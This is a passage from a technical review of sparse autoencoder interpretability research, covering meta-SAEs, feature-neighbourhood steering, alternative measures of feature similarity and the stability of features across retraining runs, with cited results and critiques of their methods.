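A meta-SAE is an SAE whose training data are the decoder vectors of another SAE. It rewrites each one as a sparse sum of broader directions:

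$$\mathbf{d}_i \approx \mathbf{b}' + \sum_m g_{im}\,\mathbf{v}_m$$

The $\mathbf{v}_m$ are the decoder vectors of the meta-SAE's units, called meta-latents, and $\mathbf{b}'$ is a constant vector. Each $g_{im}$ is zero or positive, and only a few are non-zero for any one feature. The features with a positive $g_{im}$ form a soft group around meta-latent $m$. In the colours and shapes example, with six meta-latents, we could write "blue square" exactly as 0.71 times "blue" plus 0.71 times "square", which preserves both groupings.

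*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports a meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents for an SAE with 49,152 features, trained on GPT-2 Small. The meta-SAE used an average of four meta-latents per feature and explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors, so the soft groups leave out nearly half of it. To test whether the decompositions made sense, the researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's meta-latents and asked which of five feature descriptions matched them best. The language model chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% from guessing.

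*Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the same work, compares the meta-latents of a feature for Albert Einstein with that feature's nearest neighbours in the same SAE.

| Meta-latent | Weight | Nearest feature | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and scientists | 0.31 | "Physics" | 0.50 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | Famous scientists and philosophers | 0.49 |
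| Astronomy | 0.25 | "Astronomer" | 0.47 |
| German names and words | 0.21 | Edison | 0.47 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | Famous writers and philosophers | 0.45 |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | "Scientist" | 0.43 |

The meta-latents are mostly properties of Einstein, whereas some of the neighbours are other people. A neighbourhood of these six features would leave out the German group. The weights add up to 1.46, so they need normalising before they can split a task score among the groups. Science would then get 21% of the score.

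Meta-latents can also show how split features differ. One feature for the word "talk" had a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In an SAE twice as large, the feature had split into several variants. All six that Bussmann and colleagues list kept the talking meta-latent, and most added others. For example, the variant for "talk" at the start of a sentence added one for imperative verbs. However, the researchers trained this meta-SAE on eight SAEs of different sizes, so the general "talk" direction probably occurred several times in its training data. They suspect this is largely why the direction got its own meta-latent.

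The researchers also tried steering GPT-2 with meta-latents. Replacing the model's Tokyo feature with its Paris feature changed Tokyo's country, language, continent and currency to those of Paris. Removing three of Tokyo's meta-latents and adding one for Romance-language words changed only the language and currency. The researchers found such edits by trying every combination, and some have no obvious explanation. For example, an edit using a meta-latent for words ending in "-us" moved Tokyo to France. They tested only three cities, and even the model's top answers had probabilities below 0.01%, so this is only a small demonstration that meta-latents can separate effects that one feature combines.

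Features from a smaller SAE trained on the same layer may work almost as well as meta-latents. When Bussmann and colleagues replaced the meta-latents with the most similar features from smaller SAEs and retrained only the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. But the two methods may still group features differently. The researchers built one graph linking features that share a meta-latent and another linking features that are similar to the same feature in a smaller SAE. The graphs had equal numbers of links but shared only about 29% of them.

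How well a meta-SAE works depends on the SAE it decomposes. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in ordinary SAEs' decoder vectors, but only 42% for Matryoshka SAEs of the same size.

*MetaSAEs* (Levinson, 2026) trains the main SAE and the meta-SAE together and penalises the main SAE for features that the meta-SAE can easily reconstruct. In GPT-2 large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between features' firing patterns by 7.5% and made automatic descriptions slightly more accurate, but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. The strongest penalty increased the correlation. Levinson suggests that it forces directions apart even when their overlap reflects real structure in the data. If so, soft groups partly reflect that structure, not just a flaw in SAE training.

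### Why top-scoring features may not steer best

Liu and colleagues test graded weights in the most detail, using similarity-weighted neighbourhoods to choose features for steering. Ordinary methods rank features by an activation score, keep the top $k$, and sum their decoder vectors, each multiplied by the feature's mean activation.

Liu and colleagues doubt that the top $k$ features make the best set. When they increased $k$ from 100 to 1,500, steering success rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so many of the added features contributed nothing or did harm. In another test, they kept the top 50 features and added 50 drawn at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets outperformed the original top 100. Better sets therefore exist, but the best of 32 draws could easily outperform the top 100 even if the ranking were informative.

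They also trained linear probes and compared each feature's decoder vector with the probe's direction. Similarity fell steeply with rank, but several low-ranked features were still very similar to the probe. They attribute this to feature splitting and conclude that such features may steer well despite their low scores. But a probe's direction may be poor for steering. On one of their tasks in Gemma-2-2B, steering along the probe's direction raised success only from 41.1% to 42.4%, while adding the difference between average activation vectors raised it to 60.3%.

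### Pool, core and neighbours

Their method works with any activation score:

1. Rank the features and keep the top $\alpha k$ as a pool. Liu and colleagues use $\alpha = 2$, so the pool is twice the size of the final set.
2. Add the highest-ranked feature to the core.
3. Find its $\beta$ nearest neighbours in the pool by decoder cosine, and add them to the neighbour set.
4. Repeat with the next-ranked feature until the core and the neighbour set together contain $k$ features.
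5. Multiply each neighbour's steering strength by its highest cosine with any core feature:

$$\bar f_i' = \bar f_i \cdot \max_{j\,\in\,\text{core}} \cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}_j)$$

Core features keep their full strength. Neighbours can make up most of the final set. With $k = 100$, there may be only 25 core features if each has three neighbours, and only about eight if each has twelve.

For example, take features A to D with $k = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. Mean difference ranks them A, B, C, D, so an ordinary list contains A and B. The neighbour method puts A in the core and adds D, its nearest neighbour, at a strength of 0.06 × 0.50 = 0.03. It leaves out B, even though B fires only on the task text. The method helps with concepts that have split across several features, but it can exclude a useful feature that has no close neighbours.

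The last step grades how strongly each neighbour counts but does not divide the neighbour among groups. In Liu and colleagues' results, a profanity feature is a neighbour of both an anger feature (cosine 0.20) and a feature for vulgar sexual expressions (0.24). The method uses only the higher cosine. Simple normalisation would instead assign 46% of the profanity feature to the anger group and 54% to the vulgar sexual expressions group.

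### Results on three models

Liu and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. For knowledge conflicts, success means answering from the intended source when a passage contradicts the model's memory. For sentiment, a language model rates how positive the generated text is. For detoxification, the measure is the share of outputs that are not toxic. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, when neighbours replace part of the ordinary list.

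| Model and task | Mean difference | SAIF | STA | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | +0.08 | +1.79 | +1.19 | +1.63 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | +3.02 | +1.30 | +2.15 | +1.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, detoxification | +4.50 | +1.53 | +2.21 | +1.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B, knowledge conflicts | +1.19 | +0.67 | +1.13 | +0.30 |
| Gemma-2-2B, sentiment | +0.61 | +0.79 | +0.57 | +1.99 |
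| Gemma-2-2B, detoxification | +0.02 | +0.46 | +0.70 | +4.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B, knowledge conflicts | +0.95 | +0.25 | +1.10 | +1.55 |
| Gemma-3-12B, sentiment | +2.75 | +1.25 | +2.13 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B, detoxification | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.92 | +0.16 |

The results for the two smaller models are averages over five random seeds. The median gain is 1.2 points, and 17 of the 24 gains are statistically significant at $p < 0.1$. This threshold is looser than the usual 0.05, but only about two of 24 tests would pass it by chance, so the benefit is probably real, though small. For Gemma-3-12B, 11 of 12 results improved, and the average gain across all 12 was just under one point, but Liu and colleagues report no variation between runs and no significance tests for this model. The method also adds a setting, the number of neighbours, which they tuned for each task.

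The largest gain, on detoxification in Llama-2-7B, is harder to interpret because incoherent text also counts as non-toxic. Mean-difference steering with longer feature lists made this model's output collapse, so the researchers limited the list to 100. Adding neighbours hardly changed their fluency measure, so a further collapse probably doesn't explain the gain.

Including the neighbours also doesn't guarantee that an SAE is worth using. On knowledge conflicts in Gemma-2-2B, all four improved methods scored between 59.5% and 60.1%, slightly below the 60.3% from simply adding the difference between average activation vectors.

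Controls on detoxification in Gemma-2-2B test whether the neighbours themselves matter (success rates in per cent):

| Features used | Mean difference | SAIF | STA | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top $k$ | 68.6 | 66.5 | 69.1 | 70.4 |
| Core only | 65.6 | 64.6 | 64.1 | 68.6 |
| Core plus random features from the pool | 67.0 | 65.6 | 64.1 | 69.1 |
| Ten times as many top features | 66.2 | 64.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
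| Core plus neighbours | 70.2 | 67.7 | 70.1 | 71.6 |

Adding more features from the ranking doesn't help. Random filling is also worse than the ordinary list, so the gap between real and random neighbours overstates the practical benefit. Real neighbours improve on the ordinary list by 1.0 to 1.7 points. All these success rates are lower than those in the main results for the same model and task, and the paper does not explain why.

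### Whether the graded weights help

To test the weights, Liu and colleagues left out the last step and gave every neighbour its full strength. They label this comparison as detoxification in Gemma-2-2B, but that appears to be wrong, because the four starting success rates (68.49%, 68.93%, 69.97% and 69.71%) are exactly those for knowledge conflicts in Llama-2-7B in the main results. A fuller version in the appendix covers all three tasks. All 12 of its starting rates match those for Llama-2-7B, though the columns for knowledge conflicts and detoxification appear to be swapped.

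With the labels corrected, the weights change the success rate by the following number of points:

| Llama-2-7B task | Mean difference | SAIF | STA | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | −0.16 | +0.07 | +0.93 | +0.22 |
| Sentiment | +2.34 | −0.25 | +1.63 | +0.60 |
| Detoxification | +1.52 | +1.41 | +0.57 | +0.87 |

On average, adding neighbours at full strength improves success by 1.0 point, and the weights add another 0.8. Ten of the 12 differences are smaller than the standard deviation between runs without the weights, and Liu and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison. The knowledge-conflict results are also inconsistent for SAIF and mutual information, where the main results give the success rates from the runs without weights as those of the full method.

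Even a clear improvement would not show that the grading caused it. Most of the cosines that Liu and colleagues list are between 0.2 and 0.5, so the weights mainly reduce the neighbours' strength. Multiplying every neighbour by the same constant, such as the average cosine, might work just as well, but Liu and colleagues did not test this.

Another reason for doubt is that similarity to a core feature is a poor guide to relevance among the listed neighbours, especially if the core feature has little to do with the task. For the five top-ranked features in Gemma-2-2B detoxification, six of the ten neighbours have cosines below the 0.24 bound, including the clearly relevant profanity feature. The highest cosine, 0.54, is between a feature for differing values in relationships and one for women's health issues in the workplace. If these are their highest cosines with any core feature, the weights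 leave the women's health feature with 54% of its strength and the profanity feature with only 24%.

### The missing comparison with hard groups

No published experiment seems to group the same SAE features in both graded and all-or-nothing ways and test which works better. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* uses all-or-nothing groups, assigning each decoder vector to one low-dimensional subspace. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) compares two groupings, but both are all-or-nothing, and they give 94.3% of the features the same label.

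The closest result comes from Shen and colleagues, who linked the features of one Matryoshka SAE in two ways, one allowing each feature a single parent and the other allowing several. They checked whether each link held up on new text, whether the narrower feature added anything beyond its parents, and whether a language model rated the link as sensible. The version with several parents passed all three checks in 25.4% of cases, compared with 22.4% for the single-parent version. However, the two versions also used different rules for choosing parents, and a parent link is itself all-or-nothing. Links to several parents were also less reliable on new text than links to one (35% against 60%).

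In another of their experiments, which used a fixed dictionary, links from a feature to several parents held up on new text in 35% of cases when the parents were chosen one at a time, and in 66% when they were chosen as a complete set. This favours fitting soft group memberships jointly, as a meta-SAE does with a feature's meta-latents, over comparing the feature with each group separately, as cosine weights and softmax do, although parent links differ from similarity groups.

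Graded and all-or-nothing groups would be fairly simple to compare because softmax memberships become all-or-nothing as the temperature approaches zero. Researchers could keep the SAE, the groups and the total steering strength fixed, vary only the temperature, and measure both success on the task and damage to other abilities. If no higher temperature does better than the all-or-nothing version on new prompts, graded memberships add nothing for that task.

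## Where decoder similarity misses related features

Two features can be related because they write in similar directions, fire on the same text, or change the output in similar ways. None of these guarantees the others, and a neighbour graph built from decoder vectors shows only the first.

In the running example, the decoder vectors of features A and D have a cosine of 0.50. Suppose the two features are variants of one concept that has split. A fires on 220 tokens and D on 30, and no token activates both. B has a cosine of only 0.09 with A, but suppose A fires on all 20 of B's tokens. Grouping by decoder similarity then pairs A with D, while grouping by shared tokens pairs A with B. Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and "whose" are a real example of a pair like A and D.

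Two features can have similar effects on a model's output without firing on the same tokens or having similar decoder directions. If an output equals $x_1 + x_2$, a step along (1, 0) and a step along (0, 1) both raise it by 1, although the two directions are perpendicular. Moderately similar directions can also have different effects. The directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine of 0.6, but if the output is $0.8x_1 - 0.6x_2$, a step along the first raises it by 0.8 and a step along the second leaves it unchanged. Features with nearly identical decoder vectors have nearly identical effects when a researcher steers with them at the same strength. Ablating them can still have different effects, because the effect of ablation also depends on when and how strongly each feature fires.

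### Causal links from one layer to the next

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) counted how many causal links between layers decoder similarity would miss. These links are different from similarity between features in one dictionary. For example, a feature for Texas may help activate a feature for Austin in the next layer without resembling it.

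Layer 8 of Pythia-160M takes the activation vector from layer 7 and adds to it. Part of what it adds comes from its MLP, the component that transforms each token's vector separately. Droste and colleagues trained one SAE on the vector after layer 7, one on the MLP's output in layer 8, and one on the vector after layer 8. They then looked for triples made up of one feature from each: a state feature $s$, an update feature $u$ and a target feature $t$. The score of a triple is

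$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_t \mid s,u]-\mathbb{E}[f_t\mid s]-\mathbb{E}[f_t\mid u]+\mathbb{E}[f_t]}{\mathrm{sd}(f_t)}$$

The first three terms in the numerator are the target's average activation on tokens where the named features fire, and the last is its average over all tokens. Suppose the target averages 5 where both features fire, 1 where the state feature fires, 1.5 where the update feature fires and 0.5 overall, with a standard deviation of 1. The score is (5 − 1 − 1.5 + 0.5) / 1 = 3. A high score means the target is more active where both features fire than their separate averages would suggest.

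A run over 20 million tokens produced 199 million candidate triples, and filters for rare combinations left 262,735. Droste and colleagues tested each one by ablation. On tokens where the state and update features both fired, they removed the update feature's contribution from the MLP output and ran the target SAE's encoder again. They counted an effect as strong if the target feature's average activation rose or fell by at least two of its standard deviations, and 38,125 triples (14.5%) met this threshold.

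In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's decoder vector had a cosine below 0.7 with both the state feature's and the update feature's. In 62.1%, both cosines were below 0.4. Of the 3,211 triples with an update-target cosine of at least 0.7, 70.2% had strong effects, nearly five times the overall rate. But these strong triples were only 6% of all the strong triples, so a search for high cosines misses most of the real links.

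The 88.0% figure depends on a high threshold. With 33,024 features in 768 dimensions, a feature's best match among random vectors would have a cosine of about 0.16, so even a threshold of 0.4 excludes links with cosines well above chance. In most strong triples, the state-target cosine was near zero and the update-target cosine was moderate. The same update-target pair can appear in many triples with different state features, so there are probably fewer than 38,125 distinct links. The ablation removes only the update feature, so it doesn't show that the state feature affects the target. In a smaller experiment on 4,096 top-ranked pairs, however, ablating the state feature strongly changed the update feature in 91.9% of cases.

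The result was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-scoring of 231,198 triples between layers 21 and 22. Of the 12,139 strong triples, 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7, and 18.9% had both below 0.4. The 30,000 triples with the highest update-target cosines included 68.2% of the strong ones, whereas the 30,000 with the highest state-target cosines included 13.8%, close to the 13% expected by chance. In this model, then, decoder similarity was useful for predicting what the MLP features activate but almost useless for the previous layer's features.

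### Comparing what steering does

In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measured how features affect generated text. For each of the 16,384 features in a Gemma-2-2B SAE, they steered the model with the feature's decoder vector and generated 896 texts of 32 tokens. They passed these texts back through the model and the SAE, averaged every feature's activation, and subtracted its average on unsteered texts. This gives each feature a list of 16,384 effects, and two features are similar if their lists are similar. Covering the whole dictionary requires generating about 470 million tokens, while a decoder graph takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

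Some features mainly raise the activations of other features. One fires on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", and steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Another fires on "say", and steering with it raised the activation of a feature for "hello".

In an early trial on the first 2B Gemma model, Chalnev and colleagues started from a wedding feature, repeatedly looked up features with similar effects, and kept those that seemed to fit the theme. They then did the same with decoder similarity. Both searches found features for wedding, marriage, wife, husband and relationship. The decoder search also found parents and siblings, while the search by effects found eleven others, including ceremony, venue, photography and in-laws.

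The totals of 16 features against 7 are suggestive at most. The trial covered one concept, and the researchers judged by eye which features belonged. They do not report how many features they rejected, so the method that returned more wedding features may also have returned more unrelated ones.

Their steering results are better evidence that measured effects add information that decoder vectors lack. They fitted a linear map on 50,000 examples to predict a steering vector's effects, then used it to build vectors that raise a chosen feature with few side effects. A language model rated the steered texts for topic and coherence, and the overall score was the product of the two ratings. At the best steering strength for each of nine topics, the new vectors averaged 0.36 in Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.13 for the features' own decoder vectors and 0.22 for a difference between average activation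 vectors. In Gemma-2-9B, the averages were 0.34, 0.22 and 0.25, in the same order. This suggests that steering with a feature's decoder vector is often a poor way to produce the kind of text on which the feature fires.

Features that fire on a large share of all text are the main source of error. The month feature had its largest effect on a feature that fires on 45% of tokens and has no clear meaning. That effect was more than three times the next largest. Two steering vectors that only degrade the text could therefore look similar. Dividing each effect by the affected feature's normal variation between texts should reduce the problem.

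### Features that fire together

A co-activation graph can be built from only a record of which features fire where, collected in one pass over a sample of text. For 16,384 features, the table of pair counts has 268 million entries and takes up about 1 GB.

Co-firing counts need adjusting for how often each feature fires, and the choice of adjustment determines which pairs look related. Feature A fires on 220 tokens and feature B fires on 20 of them, so their Jaccard similarity is only 0.09, even though A fires whenever B does. Jaccard similarity favours pairs that fire about equally often. The share of B's tokens on which A also fires, here 100%, is better for finding a rare feature that fires only with a common one.

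*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses such one-sided shares to find feature families. It links pairs of features with shares above 0.1, keeps the strongest links that form no loops, and points each link from the more frequent feature to the rarer one. A family is a general "parent" feature and the more specific "children" below it. Removing the parents and repeating the process yields finer families, which can overlap with the earlier ones.

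The SAEs in that study decompose embeddings, each of which is a single vector summarising a scientific paper's abstract. Families typically had five to seven features. In astronomy, children fired with their parent 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, depending on the SAE, but in computer science the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. The study doesn't compare these families with groups based on decoder vectors, and the families may look different in SAEs trained on a model's internal activations. The astronomy ratios show the main weakness of using co-activation to find variants. Siblings rarely fire together, so a co-activation graph connects them only through a parent, if they have one.

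Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often features were active on the same token in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. One group of Gemma features fires on "of" in expressions of quantity. A hub feature is active every time, and features for "one of", "some of" and "all of" are active alongside it at different strengths. On "many of", the "some of" feature is stronger than the "all of" feature, and on "almost all of" it is weaker. Someone who examined only one of these features would miss how they represent a quantity together. Clarke and colleagues chose this group because it was interpretable. They also found that groups became smaller and rarer as SAEs grew, so the method may be less useful for very large dictionaries.

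On a coarse scale, co-activation and decoder similarity agree. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted two Gemma-2-2B features as firing together if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They divided the features into a few large groups by co-activation, and again by decoder cosine. One co-activation group specialised in code and mathematics. Agreement between the two divisions was 954 standard deviations above the level for shuffled labels. With 16,000 features, even loose agreement can be many standard deviations above chance, so this figure shows that the two divisions are related but not how closely they match. Features for the same broad subject tend to have decoder vectors in the same region, but a feature's ten nearest neighbours don't necessarily fire with it.

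Shared subject matter is also the most common source of misleading links in a co-activation graph. Features for "venue" and "photographer" may fire together only because both words appear in texts about weddings. A conditional-dependence graph is meant to exclude such indirect links. It is built by predicting each feature's activation from those of other features, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Two features are linked only if each helps predict the other. If a wedding feature explains why "venue" and "photographer" fire together, the graph does not link them.

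An exploratory trial applied this to an SAE with about 131,000 features for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. It used 30 text samples, each with a shuffled control, and fitted a regression for every feature each time, which takes far more compute than counting pairs. It found 57,047 links in at least two samples, but only 302 in all 30. The controls suggest that about 3.5% of the 57,047 were due to chance. The most stable groups were mainly grammatical, such as possessive pronouns and forms of "to be". Link strength was only weakly related to decoder cosine, although many of the smallest groups consisted of near-duplicates with high cosines.

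The trial considered only pairs with correlated activations, so its graph is a subset of the co-activation graph and can't contain links that correlation misses. It can also miss links when two features are near-duplicates, because one may get all the weight, as in a sparse probe, and the other then loses its links to the rest of the dictionary.

### Grouping the parts of one computation

A circuit is the set of features a model uses to produce a particular answer. It can contain hundreds of features across many layers, so researchers simplify it by merging features that play the same role. Decoder similarity may not reliably identify these features, because features in different layers can contribute to the same step but write in different directions.

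In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) grouped Gemma-2-2B features that activate together on a single prompt. They kept the five most active features on each token in each layer, and linked features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9. They then dropped features that fire on more than 1% of ordinary text and treated each connected component as a module. Building the graph takes one pass per prompt, and ablating each component shows which ones affect the answer.

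Some modules corresponded to countries and others to kinds of fact. When Deng and colleagues ablated the China module and amplified the Nigeria module, the model answered "Abuja" to a question about China's capital. The table compares how often such edits worked for questions about ten countries, using a whole module or only the most influential feature. The last row gives the whole-module results for a task with verbs in place of countries and kinds of change, such as putting a verb into the past tense, in place of kinds of fact.

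| Edit | Switch the country or verb | Switch the fact or kind of change | Switch both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, whole module | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Countries, one feature | 83% | 83% | 75% |
| Verbs, whole module | 48% | 23% | 19% |

A group of features has an advantage over a single feature, so the comparison doesn't show that co-activation identifies the right group. To show that, Deng and colleagues would have had to compare these groups with equally large groups of decoder neighbours or of random features active on the same prompt, which they did not do. They also selected the modules by hand and merged several for some tasks.

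Unrelated features can pass the correlation threshold. If two features each fire only on the token "China", their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, whatever they represent. This may be one reason some modules for "beautiful" included features about Scotland, although the feature labels could also be wrong. Repeating the analysis with several prompts that mention the same country, as Deng and colleagues did, removes some of these accidental links.

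*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the roles of units more directly. For each prompt, it computes a unit's attribution profile, which consists of two lists: how much each input token contributed to the unit's activation, and how much the unit contributed to the logit of each of the most likely next tokens. The similarity of two units is the harmonic mean of the cosine between their input lists and the cosine between their output lists, with negative cosines set to zero. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18, so two units get a high similarity only if both their input lists and their output lists are similar. If one unit promotes the answers that the other suppresses, their similarity is zero even when the same words activate them.

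ADAG averages the similarities over prompts and then applies spectral clustering. The researcher chooses the number of groups. The experiments used neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, instead of SAE features. On questions about US state capitals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had completely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% for k-means on the combined lists. Ablating the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%, which fits the label. The paper doesn't compare its groups with groups formed by decoder similarity.

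The input lists require a gradient for every unit, which is practical for a circuit of a few hundred units but takes a lot of compute for a whole dictionary. ADAG also gives two units a similarity of zero if they never appear in the same prompt's circuit. A unit for Texas and one for California may therefore have no direct link, even if they serve the same function on different questions.

In *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi (2025) instead varies the prompt and records how each feature responds. A language model writes variants that keep the sentence structure but change the content, for example by naming a different state in a question about capitals. Fixed rules then sort the features by which tokens they fire on most strongly and how consistently. One type detects a word or concept, another responds to the relation between several words, and a third promotes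 a particular output. Measuring 40 features on five prompts takes 10 to 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while an experienced researcher needs about two hours to analyse a circuit by hand.

On a circuit of 39 features that completes "Michael Jordan plays", these groups were more consistent than cosine clusters. The share of features in a group with the same peak token was 0.425, against 0.183 for cosine clusters, and the similarity of activation patterns was 0.762, against 0.130. But the grouping rules use peak tokens and activation patterns, which gives these groups a built-in advantage on both measures. Birardi also gives cosines between activation vectors as an example of geometric clustering, so the baseline may not involve decoder vectors. The method depends heavily on the choice of prompts. When Birardi used English variants for a French prompt, the method produced no valid groups.

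### Comparing the contexts in which features fire

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, represent a feature by the contexts that activate it most. Each context is weighted in proportion to the feature's activation there, and its position is the model's activation vector at that token. To compare features from different layers, they take all the positions from the same layer, or from all layers joined. The distance between two features is the least total movement needed to turn one set of weighted contexts into the other.

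Suppose one feature has weights of 0.7 on a context about weddings and 0.3 on one about funerals, and another has weights of 0.5 on a different wedding context and 0.5 on a different funeral context. Contexts on the same subject are 0.1 apart, and contexts on different subjects are 1 apart. The distance between the features is the smallest total of weight times distance moved that turns one set of weights into the other. Here, that means moving 0.5 between the wedding contexts, 0.3 between the funeral contexts, and the remaining 0.2 from wedding to funeral, which gives 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.20 = 0.28. Two features can be close by this measure without firing on any of the same tokens, which is an advantage over co-activation.

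Cao and colleagues used this distance to match features between layers, and compared it with decoder cosine and the straight-line distance between decoder vectors. A language model described both features in each matched pair from the text that activates them, then judged whether the descriptions were similar. The table gives the share of 100 pairs judged similar, averaged over five rounds.

| Model and layers | Context distance | Decoder cosine | Decoder distance |
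|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 5 and 6 | 68.2% | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| GPT-2, 5 and 11 | 23.2% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| GPT-2, 0 and 11 | 17.2% | 12.4% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 13 | 58.6% | 20.4% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 and 25 | 33.6% | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 0 and 25 | 34.8% | 8.4% | 8.0% |

The gap is large in Gemma and small in GPT-2, but this difference may come from the kind of SAE used with each model rather than from the models themselves. The GPT-2 SAEs reconstruct the activation vector that passes from layer to layer, so a direction present in one layer can still be there in the next. The Gemma SAEs reconstruct each MLP's output, and a later MLP need not write a related concept in the same direction.

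The judging also favours the context distance, because both the descriptions and the context distance are based on the text that activates each feature. A separate test replaced features with their matches and measured the model's prediction error. For Gemma's layers 12 and 13, the error was 2.74784 with the context distance and 2.74774 with decoder cosine, so the matches judged better from their descriptions were not better substitutes.

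The same context distance can also group the features of a circuit. When it was used to sort Gemma circuits of 50 features into five groups, a language model given a description of half a group could pick out another member 60% of the time, compared with 52% for groups from decoder cosine and 55% for groups from decoder distance. In GPT-2, context distance and decoder cosine both scored 69%.

One test compared features within a single layer that respond to particular additions, such as sums whose first number is 5. Volunteers who didn't know which method had produced each match preferred the matches from the context distance. This test is closest to the problem of recognising variants in one dictionary, though it covers only a narrow family of features.

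Computing the distance requires storing activation vectors for every feature's top contexts and solving a small optimisation problem for every pair of features. A dictionary of 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs. The distance also ignores weaker activations, so two features with the same strongest contexts will look alike even if they differ on most of the text where they fire.

### Which measure for which purpose

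Decoder similarity is the best starting point for finding split variants. Split features often fire on different tokens, so co-activation can miss them, and comparing attribution profiles works only if they appear in the same prompts. The researcher can then check the context distance for a shortlist of a few dozen neighbours, few enough that the computation hardly matters. An absorbing feature, such as Chanin and colleagues' "short" feature, is unlikely to be a near neighbour of the general feature. To find one, the researcher can instead collect the cases where the general feature fails to fire and ablate the features active there.

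Features that work together often write in different directions, so co-activation on single tokens is more suitable than decoder similarity for grouping them. The share of the rarer feature's active tokens on which the other feature is also active will reveal a rare feature that modifies a common one, and a conditional-dependence graph can remove links that come only from a shared topic. Neither method shows that the model uses the features jointly, so the group still needs an ablation test.

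Attribution profiles are the most natural choice for simplifying a circuit because, unlike merging by co-activation, they keep units with opposite effects apart. The evidence for them comes from neurons, so a researcher with SAE features should compare the resulting groups with those from the context distance, the only one of these methods with a clear decoder baseline on circuits. Probe prompts help with naming the groups afterwards because they show what changes each feature's response.

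To predict the side effects of steering a feature, a researcher has to measure how steering changes the generated text. The feature's neighbours in a decoder graph can suggest other features that are likely to change, but they wouldn't have led a researcher from a feature for months to one for the digits of years. Measuring 20 shortlisted features with Chalnev and colleagues' procedure requires generating about 570,000 tokens, plus one set of unsteered texts shared by all 20.

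## Whether features and their neighbours survive retraining

A list of features attributed to a task, or a group of related features, usually comes from a single trained SAE. If researchers retrain the SAE on the same model and text but start from different random weights, they get a partly different set of features. Many solutions reconstruct the activations about equally well, and the starting weights help determine which one training reaches. A list or group may therefore reflect one training run more than the model.

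### Matching features between runs

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 512 in one run has no connection with feature 512 in another. Researchers match each feature to the one in the other run whose decoder vector has the highest cosine similarity with its own. This method can match two features to the same one. The Hungarian algorithm avoids this by finding the one-to-one matching with the highest total similarity, though the two methods usually give almost the same results.

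Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, matched features between SAEs once by decoder vectors and once by encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two with 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any other run.

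Many of the unmatched features were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its automatic description was very good at predicting where it fired. The feature it was paired with in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and fired on fragments of longer words.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between runs with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and fewer active features per token. They mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token instead of penalising the sum of all activations. SAEs trained with that older penalty agreed more closely between runs.

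Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95 runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of those runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures look better than the 30% for Llama partly because the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder vectors. With the older penalty, fewer than 1% of features were as unstable as that 10%, but the SAEs reconstructed the activations less well.

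Whether features survive retraining also depends on the amount of training text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that passed Paulo and Belrose's test rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference at 5 million, so good reconstruction does not show that the features have stopped changing.

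### Crowded features recur more often

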